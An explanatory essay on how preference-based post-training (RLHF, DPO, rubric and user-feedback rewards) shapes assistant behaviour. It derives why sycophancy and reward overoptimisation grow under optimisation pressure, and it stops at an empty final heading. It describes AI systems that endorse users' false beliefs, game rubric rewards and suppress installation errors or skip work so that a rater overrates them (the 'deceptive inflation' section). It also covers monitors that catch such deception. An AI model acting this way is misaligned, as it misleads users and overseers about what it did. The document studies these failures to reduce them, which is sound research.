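# Post-training objectives, assistant behaviour, and whether human preference is a guide to trustworthiness

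## Training objectives and the meaning of trustworthiness

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. On its own it makes a poor assistant. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because on the internet one question often follows another. Developers therefore train the model further, on different objectives, until it behaves like ChatGPT or Claude. This later training is usually called post-training, and much of it pushes the model towards answers that people prefer.

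Post-training works very well at producing answers that people like. Whether people can also rely on those answers when nobody checks them depends on the stage of training at which people give their judgements, and on what exactly they are judging.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a large amount of text through the network and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) that actually occurs. This objective does not favour truth as such. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this kind of training does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of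 a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful assistant should know about the misconception but should not assert it half the time.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The standard example of the whole pipeline is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors. Imitation is limited because somebody has to be able to write the good answer, and because the model copies mediocre demonstrations along with good ones.

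In the third step, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater, someone the developer pays to compare or score answers, picks the best one. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters rank between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He adds that the chosen answer is only better than the others shown, and that all of them may be wrong. Raters also disagree with one another; any two of the InstructGPT training raters made the same choice about 73% of the time.

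Asking a rater about every answer that the model produces during training would cost far too much. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To get from rewards to choices, most projects use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

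$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

which depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time. The gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At 50% the gap is zero, and at 90% it is about 2.2. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

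A reward model is trained on pairs of responses in which a rater has marked the one they prefer. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the preferred response. If the model scores that response 0.85 higher than the other, the penalty is 0.36, and if it scores it 0.85 lower, the penalty is 1.21. Training over tens of thousands of pairs adjusts the rewards until they best predict the raters' choices.

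Under the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The gap between two answers' rewards reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters. If nine raters in ten reject an answer because of a clumsy sentence, the gap is 2.2. If four raters in ten miss a wrong drug dosage and prefer the answer that contains it, the gap is only 0.4.

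In the last step the developer trains the assistant itself by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The assistant produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no other constraint the assistant could drift towards any strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective is therefore the reward minus β times a penalty for straying:

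$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the assistant in training and π_ref the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the assistant has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the assistant's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the assistant's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the assistant from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model has been useful.

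The number β sets the strength of the leash, and its inverse, k = 1/β, is a convenient measure of optimisation pressure, that is, of how hard training pushes towards high reward. What k does is easy to see, because the objective has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues restate it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,k\, r(x,y)}$$

In words, the ideal trained assistant multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward. For the two answers that split raters 70 to 30, if the starting model gave both equally often, the trained assistant reproduces the raters' split at k = 1. At k = 5 the ratio is about 69 to 1, and at k = 10 it is about 4,800 to 1. The assistant then almost never gives B, even though the raters only mildly preferred A.

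This route, with its separate reward model and its reinforcement learning, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is fiddly and expensive to run. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by turning the exact solution around. If the ideal assistant follows from the reward, then one can read the reward off the assistant: up to a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, it equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pairs, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser:

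$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} \right)$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability, as in Bradley-Terry. DPO does not need a separate reward model, a reinforcement learning loop or freshly generated answers during this stage of training, but it still uses the comparisons, the starting model and β. Because DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, it does not protect against faults in the comparisons. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer, either method trains the assistant to give it. Both methods are forms of preference optimisation, which means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people, choose over others.

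### Rewards that do not come from raters

The reinforcement learning step needs a number for each answer, and the number can come from anywhere.

The simplest substitute is an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, gave this approach its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that passes or fails the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution of a mathematics problem. The approach also suits code, which a developer can run against tests, and some instructions about form. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can verify the letter, but not whether the poem is good. Verifiable rewards are hard to dispute where they apply, but most of what people ask an assistant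 has no answer key. Even in mathematics, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, a correctness check doesn't settle how much reward to attach to style, consistency or length.

Where no check exists, a developer can have another language model grade responses against a written specification. This may be a general document of principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, or a marking scheme for one prompt, known as a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model draft each rubric from the question and a reference answer. The method sorts the criteria into essential ones (a fact or safety check without which the response is invalid), important ones, optional ones such as brevity, and pitfalls, and gives each a weight. A grader model then goes through the criteria and adds up a score. A rubric can include a requirement that a hurried rater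 would miss. Developers also use AI grading to save money. Lambert puts a small contract for human comparisons at around half a million dollars and reports that many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI feedback.

AI grading moves the problem of judgement to the grader and the rubric, and the reward is only as good as they are. The grader can mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric can leave out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these as two distinct sources of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to measure. It also warns that the risk grows during training, since an assistant that adapts to a rubric can make the rubric easier to exploit.

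User feedback comes from people using the product, who typically click a thumb or a heart when they feel like it, whereas raters follow instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta that predicts whether a message from the company's chatbot will receive a heart. Only about one message in a thousand does, so they assembled a million examples and raised the share of hearts among them to 10%. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the product in the second week. The hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. When Han and colleagues gave its score more weight in training, live users left up to 28% more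 hearts, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. They concluded that such a reward, used on its own, would mostly capture positive tone.

Current assistants are trained with a mixture of reward signals. Han and colleagues combined hearts with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer among the factors in its rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites several recent technical reports describing large-scale training with rubrics, model-written judgements and code-based checks. Developers also still use human choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes post-training aimed at the values in the company's constitution, and also reports that crowd workers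 help improve its models by choosing between answers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning.

Developers mostly keep secret how much each training ingredient counts. Lambert writes that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. This makes it hard to tell which objective produced a commercial assistant's behaviour. Firmer conclusions about cause require experiments in which researchers change one objective and hold the others constant.

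### Where preference training came from

Preference training began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train behaviours for which nobody could write down a reward, such as a backflip. It isn't clear what formula over joint angles and velocities would define one, and a person can't easily demonstrate one in a robot's body. But anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. The clips lasted a second or two, contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two, and about an hour of human time was enough to train the backflip.

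The main argument for the method is still that people can recognise many things they cannot specify, including many in language. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, where the standard automatic score, ROUGE, compares a summary with a reference text and correlates poorly with human judgement. They trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

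InstructGPT extended this to whatever customers asked. It drew attention because raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85% of the time. These are large improvements, whatever concerns there are about the method. The tuned models were also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should contain nothing beyond the text supplied, such as summaries, they made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, they were truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3.

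The one exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Raters preferred its outputs to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size. One small drop on one test is thin evidence, and the larger tuned models improved, but it shows that preference and TruthfulQA scores can move in opposite directions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a related tension in their instructions to raters. When a user's request conflicted with other criteria, raters put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

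### Quality, approval and predicted approval

Much confusion about preference training comes from treating three quantities as one. Suppose a tenant pastes a twelve-page lease into an assistant and asks how much notice she has to give. Page 3 sets the notice period at two months, but a clause on page 9 raises it to three for anyone leaving in winter, as she is. The assistant answers "two months" in a short, friendly paragraph.

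The true quality of this answer is low, because it is wrong and would cost her a month's rent. Human approval of it may still be high. A rater with only a few minutes finds the two months on page 3, likes the clear paragraph, and prefers it to a rival answer that reaches three months through a tangled explanation. The reward model predicts that approval from how raters have treated similar answers. Short, clear, friendly answers have done well, so it would probably score this one highly. But its prediction can differ from actual approval. For example, it might give too high a score to a version padded with six tips on moving house, which an actual rater would find tiresome.

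There is a gap between quality and approval, and another between approval and a reward model's prediction of it. Stiennon and colleagues encountered both. In an earlier project on summaries, raters thought the model's output was good while the researchers thought it was fairly poor, because the raters had been judging something other than what the researchers wanted. The second gap appeared when the researchers trained a series of models against an early reward model, with progressively weaker limits on how far each could drift from the starting model. Raters liked the summaries more at first, but with further optimisation they liked them less while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Length was one known weakness of their reward models. When people improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it,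 other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model favoured it only 63% of the time.

The remedies differ too. More data and bigger networks make the reward model a better predictor of raters. In the same project, doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8. But a perfect predictor of approval would still have recommended "two months" to the tenant. Narrowing the gap between quality and approval requires better judging. Stiennon and colleagues instructed raters in detail and checked their work, until raters agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. It helped that the task involved short Reddit posts, which a researcher can read in a minute. They acknowledged that tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate remained an open problem.

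### Trustworthiness and unattended use

"Trustworthy" is a loose word, and the argument needs a tighter one. Suppose the tenant now hands the whole business of giving notice to the assistant. It is trustworthy if it meets four conditions, whether or not anyone checks:

- It is correct: the letter gives three months.
- It is accurate about its own confidence. If it claims to be 90% sure of its reading of clauses like this one, it is right about nine times in ten.
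- It is truthful about what it did. If it reports having gone through all twelve pages, it went through all twelve.
- It stays within the authority it has. If she asked for a draft, it writes a draft and does not email the landlord.

The four conditions are separate. An assistant can get the clause wrong after warning that it was unsure, or get it right and then send a letter that nobody told it to send. All four are deliberately limited to things an outsider can in principle verify from the lease, a record of past answers or a log of actions. Ouyang and colleagues would have liked to measure honesty, meaning whether a model's output matches what it believes, but nobody could inspect the beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true.

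The most important phrase is "whether or not anyone checks", which covers both attended and unattended use. In attended use, a person examines the output before it takes effect. The tenant, for example, compares the draft letter with the lease and may find the mistake. In unattended use, the output takes effect before anyone examines it, as when the assistant sends the letter to the landlord overnight. Stiennon and colleagues observed in 2020 that a bad summary of a news article does little harm and is easy to catch by reading the article. They expected the mistakes of later systems to be harder to spot and more harmful.

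Each comparison in preference data records what somebody thought of an answer while looking at it, with limited time and knowledge. The data therefore carries direct information only about the faults that such a person notices. Whether training on it also reduces the faults that raters miss is an empirical question. It might, if the easiest way to satisfy raters is to be right. The halving of invented material in InstructGPT is some evidence for this, although the raters there could compare the answer with the source text. Training might instead increase these faults if it is easier to produce answers that only look right.

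An agent that acts overnight is the clearest case of unattended use, but a conversation can come close. If the tenant reads the answer "two months" and doesn't check it against the lease, the mistake still ends up in the notice she gives her landlord.

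## Mathematical arguments about training for approval

We can partly calculate whether preference training removes the faults that raters miss or adds to them. The exact solution of the training objective lets us work out which kinds of answer become more common as training gets stronger.

### The exact solution

For a single prompt, the ideal trained assistant π* is the starting model reweighted by an exponential of the reward, with k again the optimisation pressure:

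$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{k r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{k r(y)}\big]$$

Z is the average weight of the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why nothing beats π*, take logarithms of this definition and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = (1/k)[log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z]. Put that into the objective, with 1/k in place of β, and the π_ref terms cancel:

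$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tfrac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{k}\log Z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other distribution falls short of it by its divergence from π*, divided by k. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a similar short proof. Physicists have long known the form of π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

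The solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that model never gives stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it. At this idealised optimum, preference training only shifts probability among answers the model could already produce.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's view or conduct because the user holds it or did it, against the evidence. It often gets worse after preference training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to explain why. (They write β for what is here k.) Let g be any trait of an answer, for instance g = 1 if the answer endorses a false belief of the user's and g = 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in the average of g:

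$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{k r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when g and the exponential weight tend to be high together. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that have it carry more weight on average than those without it. The proof starts with the new average of g, which equals the old average of the product of g and the weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g and putting both terms over Z gives a fraction whose numerator is, by definition, the covariance of g and the weight.

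For a yes-or-no trait, the result is easiest to use when stated as odds. Training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of the answers that have the trait and m₀ is the average weight of those that don't.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when you stop exercising, and adds that he thinks it does. It doesn't, but 30% of the time the starting model tells him he is right. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every endorsing answer has a reward exactly 1 higher than every correcting answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap means that raters prefer the endorsement in 73% of pairs with one answer of each kind. The starting odds of endorsement are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At k = 1, training multiplies these odds by e, to 1.16, so the assistant endorses the false belief about 54% of the time. At k = 2, the multiplier is e², and endorsement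 reaches about 76%.

Because only the product of pressure and gap matters, a much weaker bias can do the same damage. If raters prefer endorsement in only 55% of mixed pairs, the gap is 0.2, and a developer might well dismiss the split as noise. But at k = 5, the exponent is again about 1, and endorsement again rises to about 54%.

The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the belief before training. If it did so only 2% of the time, a gap of 1 at k = 1 raises the rate to about 5%, and k would have to reach about 3.9 for endorsement to become as common as correction. Shapira and colleagues note that the change scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. Training therefore has little to amplify when a model is sure of a fact regardless of what the user thinks.

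A developer can also apply pressure without training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for this method, with a power of the answer's reward rank in place of the exponential weight. In the muscle example, the user sees an endorsing answer whenever the model writes at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, or 76% for four answers. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the gap doesn't matter, and a 55% preference does as much harm as a 73% one.

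### From raters' choices to the reward

So far the reward gap between endorsing answers and corrections has been an assumption. In preference training, it comes from raters' comparisons. Only mixed pairs, which contain one endorsing answer and one correction, give direct information about which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater picks the endorsing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average reward gap between endorsing answers and corrections equals this bias.

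No error by the reward model enters the argument. Whether raters really lean towards agreement, and why, is a question for experiments.

The average log-odds can favour a different kind of answer from a simple count of wins. Suppose four in five endorsing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, while the fifth is so fawning that it wins only 5% of the time. Raters then choose endorsement in 53% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds is slightly negative, at −0.09, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Endorsement therefore falls under very weak pressure, but by k = 1 it has risen from 30% to 39%. This happens because the weight of the fawning answers cannot drop below zero, while the weight of the other endorsing answers keeps growing. The average gap determines whether endorsement rises or falls only when pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, the result depends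 on which group has the highest-scoring answers.

Real choices don't always fit the Bradley-Terry model either. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues show that the bias still carries over if it is large compared with the misfit. For example, suppose all the choice probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions miss by 2 percentage points on average. Then any bias above 0.22 in log-odds is guaranteed to produce a reward that favours endorsement. A 73% preference (log-odds of 1) is well above this threshold, but a 55% preference (0.20) is just below it, so the theorem doesn't settle that case.

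### How often rewards tilt towards agreement

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant.

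The same figures mean that the reward leaned towards correction on 60 to 70% of prompts. Raters' approval does not generally conflict with the truth, and an assistant trained on it would improve on most of these questions. The exact share is uncertain because the two instructions produced answers that differed in style as well as substance, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth of tone. Some of the tilt may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, whose tilt outsiders cannot measure.

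Shapira and colleagues then tested the prediction about direction. They split the prompts by tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate, ordinary instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theorem predicts this, and the result is unsurprising because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. It does show that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers that another model gives without them. The researchers also found more sycophancy in a published model after reinforcement learning than before, but a single pair of checkpoints is weak evidence about training in general.

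### A penalty on agreement

If a reward gap causes the growth, the developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient correction. Among all the assistants that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, they pick the one closest, in KL divergence, to the assistant that ordinary training would produce. It turns out that the developer can reach it by ordinary training with one change, which is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses the false belief:

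$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \tfrac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the muscle example m₁/m₀ is eᵏ, so λ is 1 at every level of pressure. Subtracting 1 from the reward for endorsing answers makes it equal to the reward for correcting ones, so endorsement stays at 30%. If raters prefer endorsement only 55% of the time, a penalty of 0.2 is enough. The penalty doesn't change the ranking within each group, so a clear correction still becomes more likely relative to a muddled one.

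Thirty per cent is still a lot of false endorsement. The penalty removes only the false endorsement that preference training would have added, so what the model picked up earlier remains. A developer could increase the penalty, but it is harder to make the training system recognise both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. If the system penalised agreement in general, it would punish the assistant for agreeing with people who are right. Once the detector is part of the reward, training also favours false endorsements that the detector misses, such as answers that support a false belief through selective framing without stating it.

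Nobody has yet tested the minimal penalty end to end. Shapira and colleagues derived it but did not train an assistant with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and got less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is not very surprising that penalising a behaviour reduces it. We don't yet know whether the minimal penalty would keep more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

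### Overoptimisation

All of this would happen even with a perfect predictor of approval. Real reward models also make errors, and strong optimisation favours answers whose approval they overestimate. The resulting decline in actual approval, which Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries, is usually called overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Collecting new human judgements at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, optimised assistants against these smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

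The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \ln d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model and its data. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n selection improves the answers up to d = 2.5 and then makes them worse, until at d = 5 they are no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000.

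Bigger reward models and more comparisons postponed or softened the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger assistant gained less from the optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

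Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the real gain still grows as the apparent gain does. For the gold score to fall, the relation between the two scores has to change as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues think this mostly happens because the assistant leaves the range of answers on which the reward model was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length far beyond the point where it helps.

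Dropping the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, with DPO and related methods. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit these results, and correcting for length did not eliminate the problem.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can be relied on depends on how extreme the reward model's errors get. Imagine an absurd answer that the starting model gives once in a billion tries and to which the reward model mistakenly assigns a reward of a billion. An assistant that gives this answer once in a million tries raises its average reward by about 1,000. Its KL divergence is less than 0.00001, and in practice it is no more useful than before. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed,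 and no KL penalty protects against them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, then under some technical conditions more optimisation keeps improving the answers. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with inflated scores, and the best they found would have added a great deal of KL divergence for almost no reward. They add that independence probably fails in practice. The muscle example is a case of that, because the raters' error was to score wrong answers higher.

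The most recent refinement, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), accounts for the amount of data. It finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. It supports this law with a proof in a simplified model and an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. In the simplest version of the law, when data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. A developer who optimises further than the data supports risks reaching the part of the curve where true reward falls.

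All these measurements treat the gold model, or GPT-4, as the truth, so they show how far predicted approval can diverge from actual approval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the other problem, which is that raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### What the rater does not see

A careful, unbiased rater can still reward the wrong thing when the important part happens out of sight. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a robot hand. Some believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they gave it good ratings.

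*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of a rater who sees only observations, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what the assistant did and compares two pieces of work by their expected value under that belief. If developers run standard RLHF on such comparisons, the optimal assistant maximises how good its work looks to the rater on average, which may differ from how good it is.

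One of their examples, given here with round numbers, concerns software installation. A user wants a package that installs successfully half the time. A working package is worth 6, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −2. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure is worth −5, because the user doesn't know that anything is broken. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An honest attempt is therefore worth 2 on average, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0.5.

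The rater reads the log. If the installation works, a success message appears whether or not errors are suppressed. If the log is blank, the rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant skipped the job, so a blank log looks worth −5h. An attempt with errors suppressed therefore looks worth 3 − 2.5h on average, which is more than the honest attempt whenever h is below 40%. If h is 10%, suppressing errors looks worth 2.75 but is really worth 0.5, and training on the rater's choices produces an assistant that suppresses errors.

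Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained assistant makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the truly best assistant would, and looks better as a result. The definition does not require an intention to mislead.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. Change the example so that a successful installation leaves no message, while errors always show. The assistant can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked, but the clutter takes 1 off the value of a success. A quiet attempt is still worth 2, and an attempt with detailed logging is worth 1.5. Let q be the rater's confidence that a blank log means success. Skipping the job always leaves a blank log, so it looks worth 6q. The quiet attempt looks worth only 3q − 1, since half the time it ends in a visible error. Skipping therefore looks better than the quiet attempt at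 every level of trust. If q is above 25%, the assistant learns to skip the job. If q is lower, it learns to use detailed logging, even though a quiet attempt is worth more. Lang and colleagues call the second outcome overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value so that the rater will not underestimate its work.

Their main theorem assumes that each state of the world always gives the rater the same observation. Under that assumption, if the assistant that looks best is not the one that is best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The argument extends to DPO. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality: a worse assistant can look best only if the rater's error in its favour exceeds any error in favour of the best assistant by at least the value lost.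 With errors suppressed and h at 10%, the rater's error is 2.25 and the value lost is 1.5.

In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the trained behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory puts the thresholds. This confirms the logic but leaves open how often real raters are in such a position. They easily could be, since an agent that runs commands or reads web pages does much of its work where no rater looks. *RLHS* (2025) also points out that the model covers only the interaction itself, so it leaves out the harm that a misled user suffers later.

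A developer could try to correct for what the rater believes. If the developer knows that a rater took a blank log to mean the job was skipped, they could treat the rating as a judgement of skipping. Lang and colleagues tried this on their toy examples, and it led to the best behaviour in three cases out of four. But if a rater sees the same success message whether or not errors were suppressed, their choices can't express a preference between the two, so no algorithm can recover that preference from the choices. The 2025 follow-up adds that nobody can model a person's beliefs precisely in practice.

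Li and colleagues instead add a second model, a monitor, which reads the whole record of the agent's actions and makes accusations of deception. A verifier checks these, and each confirmed accusation lowers the agent's reward. Deception no longer raises the agent's reward overall if the penalty exceeds what the agent gains by deceiving and the verifier's errors are too small to make a false accusation score better than a true one. In experiments with small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters), the method reduced several kinds of deception. The penalty follows the same logic as the one on agreement and also depends on a reliable detector.

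### When training for approval improves truthfulness

By the covariance theorem, preference training can either increase or reduce false claims. If raters prefer the correction in 73% of mixed pairs, endorsement of the muscle myth falls from 30% to about 14% at k = 1 and to about 5% at k = 2. When raters can recognise the truth and care about it, preference training makes an assistant more truthful, and harder training strengthens the effect. This is consistent with InstructGPT, where invented material fell by half and raters could check the source text.

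Training can reduce endorsement even when raters usually prefer it to correction. Suppose endorsement has a reward of 1 and most corrections have a reward of 0, but one correction in twenty is so clear and tactful that it has a reward of 3. Raters then choose endorsement in 70% of mixed pairs. At k = 1, the assistant's rate of endorsement rises from 30% to 37%, but at k = 2 it falls to 13%, because the exponential weight increases most for the excellent corrections. This fall depends on the reward model being accurate about rare, high-scoring answers, where overoptimisation makes it least reliable.

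The developer can also add other rewards, since the exponential formula applies to the total. If endorsement has a reward 1 higher than a correct answer, an automatic check that adds 2 to the reward of every correct answer makes endorsement's reward 1 lower.

The strongest guarantee requires raters to see everything that matters. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If raters observe whole sequences of events and choose between pairs of them with Bradley-Terry odds based on true value, then enough comparisons determine the value of every sequence up to a constant, and therefore the best behaviour. The raters may be noisy, because noise averages out over many comparisons, but they must not have a consistent bias or a blind spot. The starting model must also give the true answer at least occasionally, because otherwise training has no true answer to reweight.

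### What the idealisations leave out

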